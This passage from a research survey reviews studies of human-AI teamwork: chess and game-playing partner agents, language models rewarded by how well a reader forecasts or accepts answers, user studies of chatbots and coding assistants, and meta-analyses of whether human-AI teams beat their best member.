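All three engines lost badly to Leela alone but beat it when both sides had a weak partner. Being weaker or more like the partner doesn't explain this, because teams with Maia in the strong role lost heavily. In tag team, the expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21.

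Some of that gap comes from trapping the other team's weak player. Hamade and colleagues tested one version of the expector that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. Against Leela's team, the trap-setting version won 62.5% of the points and the helping version won 57%. In hand and brain, the tree engine's choices led its own partner to slightly worse moves, and its gains came from the opponents' mistakes. Most shared tasks have no opponent to trap, so the helping-only result is probably the better guide to them.

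The engines also did worse with partners they weren't built for. The expector's median score fell to 53.3% when it was paired with models of 23 individual players but still used a generic Maia to predict their moves, though it won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23. It scored only 44% with a version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, that was weakened to Maia's strength but had a very different style. Real players might differ from Maia in other ways, and they can learn from their partner over several games. Hamade and colleagues call tests with people the natural next step.

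### Agents that account for what people believe

The human models described so far predict what a person will do but not how the person interprets the agent's moves. Suppose a person and an agent must fetch a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, and the hydrant is closer to the person. An agent that expects the person to take the closest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If the agent heads for the hydrant instead, the person may see this and fetch the extinguisher, which can be faster for the pair.

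Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, model this interpretation with Bayes' rule. The person starts with some belief about the agent's goal and updates it after each move:

belief in a goal ∝ starting belief × probability of the observed moves if that were the goal

Suppose the person thinks a star and a triangle are equally likely goals. If a step upwards has a 60% chance when the agent is heading for the star and 30% when it's heading for the triangle, the person's belief that the goal is the star rises to 67% after one such step and 80% after two. The researchers trained a network on the moves of 152 people to estimate these chances. It correctly predicted 79% of new people's moves, compared with 45% for a rule that assumes everyone takes the shortest path.

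They used this model to train an agent for a game on an 8-by-8 grid. The person and the agent each have a star and a triangle they can reach, and they score only if both reach the same shape without colliding. They can see each other move but can't communicate. The table shows average rewards in simulated games:

| Simulated partner | Self-play agent | Fictitious Co-Play agent | Agent trained on human moves | Belief-aware agent |
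|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Moves like a person but ignores the agent's goal | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Moves like a person and infers the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The belief-aware agent does best only if its partner tries to infer its goal. To test whether people do this, Yu and colleagues had 400 online workers each play 30 games with one of five agents, assigned at random. The fifth agent came from a method that trains partners to be as varied as possible.

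The belief-aware agent scored significantly higher with people than all the other agents. Fictitious Co-Play and training on human moves did not differ significantly, so this study doesn't replicate the clear advantage Fictitious Co-Play had in Overcooked. In one layout, the belief-aware agent moved up early, towards the star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. The self-play agent moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people reached the same shape as the agent. In another layout, the two agents did about equally well.

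The belief-aware agent also beat the self-play agent and the agent trained on human moves when 300 people played a simpler version of the game. Both games depend heavily on guessing a partner's goal, so they favour this method. In a related experiment, people identified an agent's goal from its movements only 55% to 60% of the time unless the researchers had trained the agent to make its goal obvious.

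### Why people may not choose the highest-scoring partner

These methods train agents to maximize the score, but people don't always prefer the partner that scores highest. In the Overcooked study by Strouse and colleagues, people made about as many deliveries with the group-trained agent as with the human-model agent, but they clearly preferred the human-model agent.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, studied this gap in Hanabi. Each of 241 participants played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight, and rated both agents on qualities such as trust, predictability and teamwork. The researchers combined six of the answers into a teamwork rating.

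Participants earned more money when their teams scored higher, but the correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was only 0.35. It fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that played at random, which means the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

An agent's average score with other AI partners did not significantly predict its rating once the random agent was excluded. The two agents with the highest average scores received low ratings, even though one was trained with a method similar to Fictitious Co-Play. Agents designed to rely less on private conventions received some of the highest ratings.

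People seemed to react strongly to moves that looked like obvious mistakes. They could press a button to mark a move as questionable, and in 43% of the card plays they marked, the agent already knew the card could not be played. Siu and colleagues suggest that even a good move can damage trust if its benefit appears too late for the person to see.

A person may also dislike a partner that does most of the work. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. The researchers wrote rules for five agents instead of training them. Each person played with two agents and chose a favourite, first with one number of targets on screen and then with the other. The table shows how often people chose each agent over its rival:

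| Agent's rule | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Avoids the targets the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Also stays in the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Also pauses before picking each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Also goes for low-value targets | 67% | 44% |

With up to five targets, the agent that ignored the person produced the highest team score and was the least popular. It scored the most points, while its human partners scored the fewest. The gap between the person's score and the agent's score predicted people's choices well, though neither score did so alone. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already chasing.

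The team's total score doesn't show this difference. If an agent scores 70 and the person 30, the team has 100 points, five more than if the agent scores 48 and the person 47. The experiment suggests that many people would prefer the agent that scores 48. Participants received a flat $5, so choosing a lower-scoring partner didn't reduce their pay, and people with more at stake might choose differently.

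The score also leaves out the effort of working around a partner, such as stepping aside for an agent that won't change its route. Team utility would subtract this effort, but the training rewards in these games don't.

People's preferences and team performance don't always conflict. The agent that avoided the person's targets came close to the highest team score when targets were scarce. When targets were plentiful, it did at least as well as the agent that ignored the person. Siu and colleagues propose adding measures of behaviour to the training reward, such as a penalty for moves that look irrational. They doubt that one reward would work for every task, since people liked varied play in Hanabi but might want a partner on a production line to repeat the same action.

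## How are language models trained on how well their users do?

Unlike developers of game-playing agents, chatbot developers seldom have a team score to train on. They usually test a model on questions with known answers, without a user. A user has to put the question into words, read the reply and decide whether to believe it, and the model's advantage can be lost at any of these steps. Some researchers have therefore added a reader to training and rewarded the model based on what the reader concludes.

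### Test scores and users' results

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave online workers exam questions from MMLU on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, and earned 10 cents for every right answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also asked the models all 396 questions directly, 50 times each.

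When the models answered directly, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The gap in accuracy between their users was 9 points for people who could consult the chatbot at once and 5 points for people who had to try the question themselves first. On mathematics, GPT-4o's users did significantly better than people without help but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone.

Much of that loss came from how users asked. A test like MMLU assumes that the user copies out the question, the model answers it, and the user submits that answer. A separate copy of GPT-4o, used to label the transcripts, classified only 34% of the conversations as following this pattern. In a set of more than 300 conversations where the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always got right when tested directly, GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36%, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer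 in 21%. Users had often asked a related question or left out information needed to solve the problem.

The team loss at the start of this report assumes that the model sees the whole case x when it gives its answer m(x). But a chatbot sees only what the user types, so improving m(x) may not improve the reply the user gets.

Conversation also helped in some cases. When people tried a question first, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones. Some users correctly answered questions that the model almost always got wrong in direct tests. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the right answer, probably because of how the user asked.

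These effects make users' results hard to predict. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy when working alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues estimated that this correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if working through a user made no difference. Combining the model's accuracy with people's unaided accuracy in a formula raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

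Programmers' results follow the model's test scores more closely, though not in proportion. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people, most of them computer science students, solve short coding tasks for 35 minutes. Some worked without a model, and the others had either a chat window or an autocomplete tool, which suggests code as the programmer types. The models could not see the task description unless the programmer typed it in. People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task.

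| Model | Time per task compared with no model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds shorter | – | 6.9 |

Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no group with a model completed significantly more tasks than the group without one. The researchers added the GPT-4o group later instead of assigning people to it at random.

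The chat version of CodeLlama-34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, a standard coding test, and its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34B, but its users were only about 8% faster. These estimates are rough because each group had 25 to 35 people. The interval for the 8% figure runs from 11% slower to 25% faster.

### Acceptance and the timing of suggestions

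If a developer had used acceptance rates or ratings as the reward, CodeLlama-7B would have scored higher than CodeLlama-34B, even though people using the 7B model were no faster than people with no model. Participants complained that the 34B model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow, but neither problem seems to have slowed them down much.

Whether an accepted suggestion is still in the code a minute later may be a better signal than acceptance alone, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34B stayed in more often than code from CodeLlama-7B, and the first two models also saved programmers more time. Mozannar and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on records of which suggestions programmers accept and which they keep.

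The same data are relevant to when an assistant should offer suggestions. The autocomplete tool showed a suggestion when the programmer stopped typing for more than two seconds or pressed a key to request one. Programmers accepted 11.3% of all suggestions and were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept one they had requested. Several said frequent suggestions broke their train of thought.

Suppose an accepted suggestion saves the user ten seconds and a rejected one wastes two. A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance then wastes 0.8 seconds on average, while one with a 30% chance saves 1.6. The assistant should only show suggestions with at least a one in six chance of acceptance. TeamRules applies a similar rule to its advice.

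But a timing rule trained to predict acceptance would share the flaw described above, because it would treat every accepted suggestion as equally useful. The benefit also seems to depend on the task. With a model, people were 26% faster at rearranging data and 17% faster at editing existing code, but 11% slower at algorithm puzzles. Programmers chose when to request a suggestion, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that a system could choose those moments for them.

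### Rewarding the reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to write paragraphs that help a reader make good predictions. The model writes a paragraph about a topic. A reader then faces a question on that topic and gives each possible answer a probability, based on the paragraph. The model earns

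reward = log of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer

This reward is log-loss with the sign reversed, applied to the reader's forecast instead of the model's own, and it discourages overconfidence. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model's paragraph leads the reader to forecast exactly 60% and 40%, the average reward is −0.67. If the paragraph sounds more certain and the reader forecasts 90% and 10%, the average falls to −0.98, and at 99% and 1% it falls to −1.85. By contrast, the expected-utility score that Bansal and colleagues used in 2020 could rise when a model became overconfident.

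Training with this reward also doesn't require knowing what the reader will do with the information. The same mistake may have different consequences for a doctor and an insurer, but each can work out their own best decision from an accurate forecast. Different wordings, such as "I estimate a 60% chance" and "probably", earn the same reward if they lead the reader to the same forecast.

Before applying this reward, the researchers had to teach the model to express doubt. They had it write many paragraphs in reply to each prompt, and a second language model merged these into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. For example, if 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the merged paragraph would express high confidence in that band. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the merged paragraphs, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward above.

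During training, a pair of small neural networks stood in for the reader. One listed the answers that the paragraph supported, and the other gave each answer a probability. Both had learned to copy the forecasts of a larger language model that played the reader. The probabilities did not automatically add up to one, so the researchers penalized any deviation. Without this penalty, a paragraph could have received a high reward for making the reader confident in several conflicting answers.

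They compared the calibrated model with one trained on the same questions but rewarded only when its paragraph contained the right answer. People who read the calibrated model's paragraphs made significantly better calibrated forecasts, which were at least as accurate. Results were similar with simulated readers, including on science and biomedical questions that the model had not trained on. The calibrated model also did better at writing biographies of 500 people, another new task. Some of its advantage in accuracy there may come from making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

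Simulated readers of the small model's paragraphs were about as well calibrated as readers of GPT-4's, but far less accurate. They knew how far to trust the text, but the small model often lacked the knowledge to give them the answer.

### Rewarding the right acceptances

Many users never form a forecast and simply believe an answer or don't. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models for this situation. A language model playing the speaker answers a trivia question, and a second one playing the listener accepts or rejects the answer. The reward is a ranking of the four possible outcomes:

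| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Best | Middle |
| Answer is wrong | Worst | Best |

The ranking treats a mistaken acceptance as worse than a mistaken rejection. This order suits medical questions better than casual ones, and the researchers acknowledge that other uses may need a different order.

To create the training data, the researchers had Mistral-7B answer each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. Mistral-7B also played the listener, with instructions to ignore what it knew and judge only how confident the answer sounded. It did this poorly, so the researchers deleted the answer from each response and left the surrounding wording. They counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median. They then built about 14,000 pairs of a better and a worse response to the same question, and fine-tuned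 the speaker to make the better one more likely.

They then showed people answers to 100 trivia questions and asked them to accept or reject each one. The test left out questions whose answers people already knew.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

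The bottom row is the totals of 79 and 78 answers minus the other rows. The model gave 37 right answers both times, so its standalone accuracy barely changed. But people made the right choice on 69% of the answers after training, up from 52% before. The drop in how often people accepted wrong answers was statistically significant, although only five people took part.

This test compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so it doesn't show how much the listener contributed. The tests with a simulated listener do show this, because they also included training that rewarded only right answers. The listener's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54 before training, 0.58 after training that rewarded only right answers, and 0.74 after training with the full ranking.

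After training, the model also declined to answer about a quarter of the questions in the simulated tests, up from under 1%, although none of its training examples had shown it declining. Its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose from 0.27 to 0.55, and its score for informative answers fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

The reward does not depend on why the listener accepted an answer. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered December, claimed 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users may find this tone rude. The ranking penalizes the same tone when the answer is wrong, which a reward based on user approval would not necessarily do.

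### What a simulated user can stand in for

In both methods, the reader in training was a program, and the researchers told readers to set aside what they knew, to simulate users who depend on the model for information. So h(x), the person's own judgement, has almost no effect on the loss. The model learns to report how reliable it is, but the loss does not train it to specialise in what its users get wrong.

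A simulated user seems to be good enough for reading tasks. Band and colleagues argue that reading a paragraph for its likely answers is not hard, and their simulated and human readers agreed closely. In LACIE, results with the simulated listener suggested that people would reject many more of the model's right answers after training, but they rejected only one more than before.

Simulating how people ask is harder. Chang and colleagues built a simulated user from GPT-4o. It receives an exam question, writes messages to the chatbot and submits an answer when it thinks the conversation has settled the matter. They fine-tuned it on real conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how closely several methods predicted real users' accuracy on each question, as a correlation:

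| Method of prediction | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tested alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Earlier simulated user, from prompts only | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| New simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| New simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without real conversations to learn from, the simulated users did no better than testing the chatbot alone, and mostly did worse. Their main fault was that they did not make human mistakes, so they predicted perfect accuracy on far too many questions. Fine-tuning fixed much of this, but for Llama it improved on testing the chatbot alone by only 0.04.

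This fault matters even more in training than in testing. A developer could have a simulated user hold a whole conversation with the chatbot and reward the chatbot if the user ends with the right answer. That would target users leaving out information, the largest source of lost accuracy in the *ChatBench* data. But if the simulated user always copies out the full question, training never rewards the chatbot for asking for missing information. Programmers in the study by Mozannar and colleagues wanted this kind of help, and one suggested that the chatbot "could ask clarifying questions".

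The fine-tuned simulator has also predicted results only for the two chatbots it learned from. Training changes the chatbot, and people may talk to the new version differently. McLaughlin and Spiess raised the same problem with records of how managers respond to one recommendation algorithm. A developer would probably need to collect new conversations during training.

### What people rely on

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) defines *overreliance* as relying on a model beyond its capabilities, for instance by accepting a wrong answer. It groups the causes by how correct the model seems, how correct users think they are, and what users stand to gain or lose. Of these, the rewards described above affect only how correct the model seems.

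Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed all three in a trivia tournament between teams of experienced players. The 23 players chose their AI teammates from 16 agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have overtaken. On some questions, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence and explanations before settling on a final answer.

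The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have reached by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. In *ChatBench*, by contrast, GPT-4o's users did worse on mathematics than GPT-4o alone. This is probably in part because the trivia agents worked from the actual question and didn't rely on people to relay it. The question writers had also looked for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses.

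One of the researchers watched recordings of the tournament and noted why teams changed their answers:

| Reason for the final choice | Share of decisions | Right when teams used it |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| The agents' confidence scores | 2.2% | 52.3% |

The players rarely used the confidence scores, which were of little use anyway when the agents and the people disagreed. Each agent's builder had set its own scale, so an answer with 90% confidence from one agent could be less likely to be right than an answer with 80% from another. Calibrating one model solves only part of this problem, because a user who consults several models needs their scores to be comparable.

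An agent's agreement could also mislead teams. Overall, teams ignored a correct agent in only 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. But when one agent repeated the team's own wrong answer and the other was right, teams failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. LACIE's listener can't show this effect because it never has an answer of its own.

Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used similar words to the question, though these features were poor predictors of a correct answer. Showing an understanding of the question was one of the best predictors. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked high in predicting both correct answers and players' choices. If a simulated listener shares these habits, a model trained to get it to accept answers could learn to add quotations. The reward would discourage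 this only where quotations led the listener to accept wrong answers.

The players improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed on the hardest questions, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. A listener that stays fixed throughout training doesn't adapt to the speaker in this way. Strouse and colleagues' fixed partners in Overcooked had the same limitation.

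On other questions, agents could answer without asking the team, and a team could *mute* an agent to prevent this. When one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question whose answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than would have been best, often after the agent had lost the team points.

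All of these rewards and tests need a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also ask language models about careers, relationships and ethical choices, where no answer key exists and overreliance is hard to detect. They also warn that people who let a model do their thinking gradually lose the skill to check it. A reward for one forecast or one accepted answer can't measure that loss, which appears only after many conversations.

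## How large are the gains, and how far can they be trusted?

Most experiments so far compare a team using a model trained for teamwork with a team using an ordinary model. A gain shows that the training helped, but the person or the model might still have done better alone. A stricter test, complementarity, requires the team to beat its best single member. The team must also beat the ordinary model working alone, because a model trained for teamwork often gives up standalone accuracy. A team could therefore beat its own model easily and still do worse than the ordinary one.

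A team that performs worse than the model alone can still be useful. A hospital may need a doctor to make the final decision for legal or safety reasons, and the model then only has to help the doctor decide better than they would alone. Without such a reason, leaving the person out would give better decisions.

### How often do teams beat their best member?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers put every result on a common scale, *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the typical spread is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

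On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Teams outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They point to an earlier experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and teams 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and teams 69%, so people working with the AI would have done better to accept its every recommendation.

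More than 95% of the systems used the advice arrangement. Losses appeared in tasks where people chose from fixed options. In tasks where they created something open-ended, such as a text, the average gain of 0.19 was not statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

These averages describe human-AI teams in general, since the researchers did not compare models by training objective. Results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts how any one system will do. The test may also be slightly harsh. When a person and a model are about equally good, whichever scored higher by luck counts as the better member, which raises the score the team has to beat.

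The same three researchers have since studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and screen papers and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The results were similar, with human-AI teams at a g of 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the human or the AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

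In the 2026 data, teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That fits the case for deferral, but the studies differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues say the pattern doesn't establish a cause. In health care, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

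### Results for models trained for the team

The table applies both tests to systems that developers trained or designed for the team. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy unless the row gives another unit.

| System | People | Gain over the comparison team | Result against the best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted model (Mahmood and colleagues) | Real | +7 | +2 |
| Single model trained on the team loss (Amin and colleagues) | Simulated | +1.8 | +1.0 |
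| Two specialists, more confident one advises (Amin and colleagues) | Simulated | +6.0 | −7.5 |
| Linear model retrained on the team score, four real datasets (Bansal and colleagues) | Simulated | −0.02 to −0.08 in payoff | 0 to +0.07 in payoff |
| TeamRules, neutral person, Fico data (Wolczynski and colleagues) | Simulated | +3.0 | +1.8 over the person; rules alone not compared |
| Altered confidence display (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | Real | +8.5 on paintings, +1.7 on cities | Unclear; advisor alone reached 90.1% and 87.5% |
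| Learned rule for when to advise (Noti and Chen) | Real | +0.011 in quadratic score | About −0.02 in quadratic score |
| Recommendations designed to complement managers (McLaughlin and Spiess) | Real | Better | Better than both |
| "Defer" output, CIFAR10H photographs (Mozannar and Sontag) | Recorded answers | +1.2 | +1.1 over the person; model alone not compared |
| Joint training on past decisions, fee of 0.1 (Gao and colleagues) | Recorded answers | About +4% in reward | About +4% in reward |

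The comparison team usually has an ordinary model, but the rule on when to advise is compared with a team that always sees the advice, and the two deferral systems are compared with a team trained in sequence. In the payoffs used by Bansal and colleagues, the person alone earns 0.5 per case, and an ordinary model alone earns its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones. By these payoffs, the retrained teams tied with the person on two datasets and beat the better of person and model by 0.003 on the hospital data and 0.067 on German credit.

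The game-playing agents are missing because those studies compared pairs of players with other pairs. The language models trained with a reader are also missing, because the readers depended on the model for the answer and could add little themselves.

The confidence-weighted model has the most direct evidence from tests with people. The human-AI team using the ordinary model did worse than that model alone, as such teams usually do, by five points. With the confidence-weighted model, the team did two points better than the ordinary model alone.

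The two-point difference is too small to rely on. Each group of workers gave roughly 1,170 answers, so a team score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points even if every answer were independent. Answers from the same worker are not independent, so the true margin of error is wider. Mahmood and colleagues report a significance test for the seven-point difference between the teams but none for the two-point one. The result is good evidence that training for the team can improve on an ordinary advisor, but weak evidence that the team was better than the ordinary model alone.

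McLaughlin and Spiess's result, from hypothetical hiring decisions, is the only other one in the table in which real people working with a model did better than either did alone.

### Would the gains survive a stronger model?

Both studies with photographs of dogs and objects capped the models at about 65% accuracy to leave room for people to contribute, so the gains come from a situation the researchers created on purpose.

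As a rough calculation, suppose full training produced a model that is right on 95% of both objects and dogs. People keep their own answers on objects, where they are right 86% of the time, and take the model's advice on dogs. The team would then be right on 90.5% of the photographs. Training for the team could at best remove the remaining mistakes on dogs, which would raise the team to 93%, still two points below the ordinary model alone.

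Mahmood and colleagues ran simulations at other target accuracies, but these only partly answer this objection. The researchers report that the team using the complementary model consistently outperformed "the standard AI", which could mean the ordinary model alone or a team using it. Either way, the people were simulated, so the result doesn't show how workers would respond to a stronger advisor.

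The cap could still stand in for the many tasks in which models are no better than people. But early stopping produces mistakes that are unusual in that more training would fix them, so the weighting can determine which photographs the network learns first. When a model is wrong because the record leaves out something important, no weighting can supply the missing information. This may be why Bansal and colleagues found such small gains on hospital and court records, even when they searched directly for the best model.

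The human-AI team using the two-specialist system scored 7.5 points lower than the system alone (75.1% against 82.6%). Based on these figures, a developer who is free to let the system decide alone should do so.

People can improve on the results of a model that is more accurate than they are overall. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of them, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several people on 80.6%. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's vote for the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the vote 71.3%, so combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. When people could also see web evidence that the AI had found, combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

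Jain and colleagues used a confidence threshold instead of training the AI for the team. They picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain is probably a little overstated. But a range of thresholds beat the AI alone, so the choice of threshold can't explain all of the gain. The system also needed several people per sentence. Still, it is a simple alternative that a team-trained model should have to beat, and it worked because people were better than the AI on sentences that could be identified from the AI's confidence.

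### Matching a model's mistakes to its users

Developers can also adjust an existing classifier to make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues tested whether this helps if the adjustment suits the users. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and label each vessel as flowing or stalled.

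Each player judged 40 clips alone and later 40 with a simulated assistant, after a practice round with feedback. Half of the clips in each set showed stalled vessels. All three assistants were right 75% of the time, but on different clips:

| Assistant | Right on stalled vessels | Right on flowing vessels | Players alone | Players with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 72% |
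| Rarely raises a false alarm | 55% | 95% | 66% | 72% |
| Rarely misses a stall | 95% | 55% | 68% | 77% |

Players working alone caught only 57% of the stalled vessels and recognised 75% of the flowing ones. The third assistant was strong on stalled vessels, where players were weak, and its users caught 72% of them. Its users also improved on flowing vessels, from 77% to 81%, even though the assistant was wrong on nearly half of those, so they evidently rejected many of its false alarms.

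The differences between the three assistants were not statistically significant overall, and the study was too small to detect moderate ones. The clear effect was among the 33 intermediate players. Those who used the third assistant improved from 70% to 80% accuracy, and six of the eight beat the assistant's own 75%. Those who used the other two gained about four points, which was not significant. The weakest players improved with any assistant, from 51% to 67%, but would have done better by copying its answers. The nine best players stayed at 88%.

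The finding about middling players depends on eight people in a group that the researchers defined using the results, so it needs replication. It also depends on the mix of clips. In the ordinary game, where players see four flowing vessels for every stalled one, the assistant that rarely misses a stall would be right only 63% of the time, and the one that rarely raises a false alarm would be right 87% of the time. If players kept their hit rates from the experiment, teams with either assistant would be right on about 79% of clips. The advantage of the better-matched assistant would disappear, and both teams would be less accurate than the second assistant alone. Accuracy may be the wrong measure if a missed stall does more harm than a false alarm, but then the developer needs to know how much more.

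### Simulated people and estimated confidence

When researchers simulate people, they often score a model using the same acceptance formula they used to train it, as Bansal and colleagues and Amin and colleagues both did. A good score then shows that the training worked as intended, provided people behave like the formula. In their abstract, Amin and colleagues report results on "real-world data" for people assisted by the ensemble, but only the photographs and the error rates behind the simulation were real.

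Using the same formula for both purposes doesn't always inflate the result, since the single model gained 1.8 points with simulated people and seven with real workers.

The training weights are another source of error, because for about 95% of the training photographs Mahmood and colleagues used a network's estimate of how confident people would be. In the experiment with real workers, errors in these estimates could only make the advisor suit the workers less well, so the seven-point gain came despite any such errors. In the later simulation, the estimates also determined how confident the simulated people were, so errors would not show up as a mismatch between the model and its users.

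### Online workers and short sessions

Much of the evidence from real people comes from paid online workers, who have little at stake and, on some tasks, little skill. This could make them easier to help than professionals, but the reviews don't support a simple correction for it. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found no significant difference between types of participant, while in the 2026 data online workers benefited less from AI than other people did.

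To help professionals, a developer also has to find cases that these professionals get wrong and on which they will take advice. In the Stall Catchers study, the best players made mistakes on 12% of the clips, and none of the three assistants reduced that share. Nine players are too few to settle whether gains among novices carry over to professionals, but the result is a reason not to assume that they do.

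Sessions were also short, with 18 photographs per worker in the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues. People had little time to learn when their AI advisor fails, so the studies may understate what a practised team could do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Teams did somewhat better in experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations were associated with gains over the best member when people got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. These are comparisons between studies, and the researchers call for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

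Practice can also remove a gain. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of fact-checkers, people working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy. On the sentences the AI was unsure about, the web evidence that had helped them earlier no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. Passing those sentences to people still gave a higher combined accuracy (90.3%) than using the AI alone.

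A model trained to cover people's weaknesses has the same problem, because its weights are based on the people in the pilot study. If users improve on the hard cases, the model still gives up accuracy on other cases to provide help they no longer need.

### Repeats and field trials

Few of these results have been independently replicated. The seven-point gain comes from a single experiment, and the later study from the same university recruited no new participants. The UK replication of the altered confidence display covered only two of the four tasks, and Fictitious Co-Play's advantage over agents trained on human moves did not reappear in the later grid game.

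None of the systems in the table was in use in a hospital, bank or court when researchers measured its gains. The Alibaba warehouse study comes closest to a field result, but it found only that packing was faster and didn't test whether the team beat its best member.

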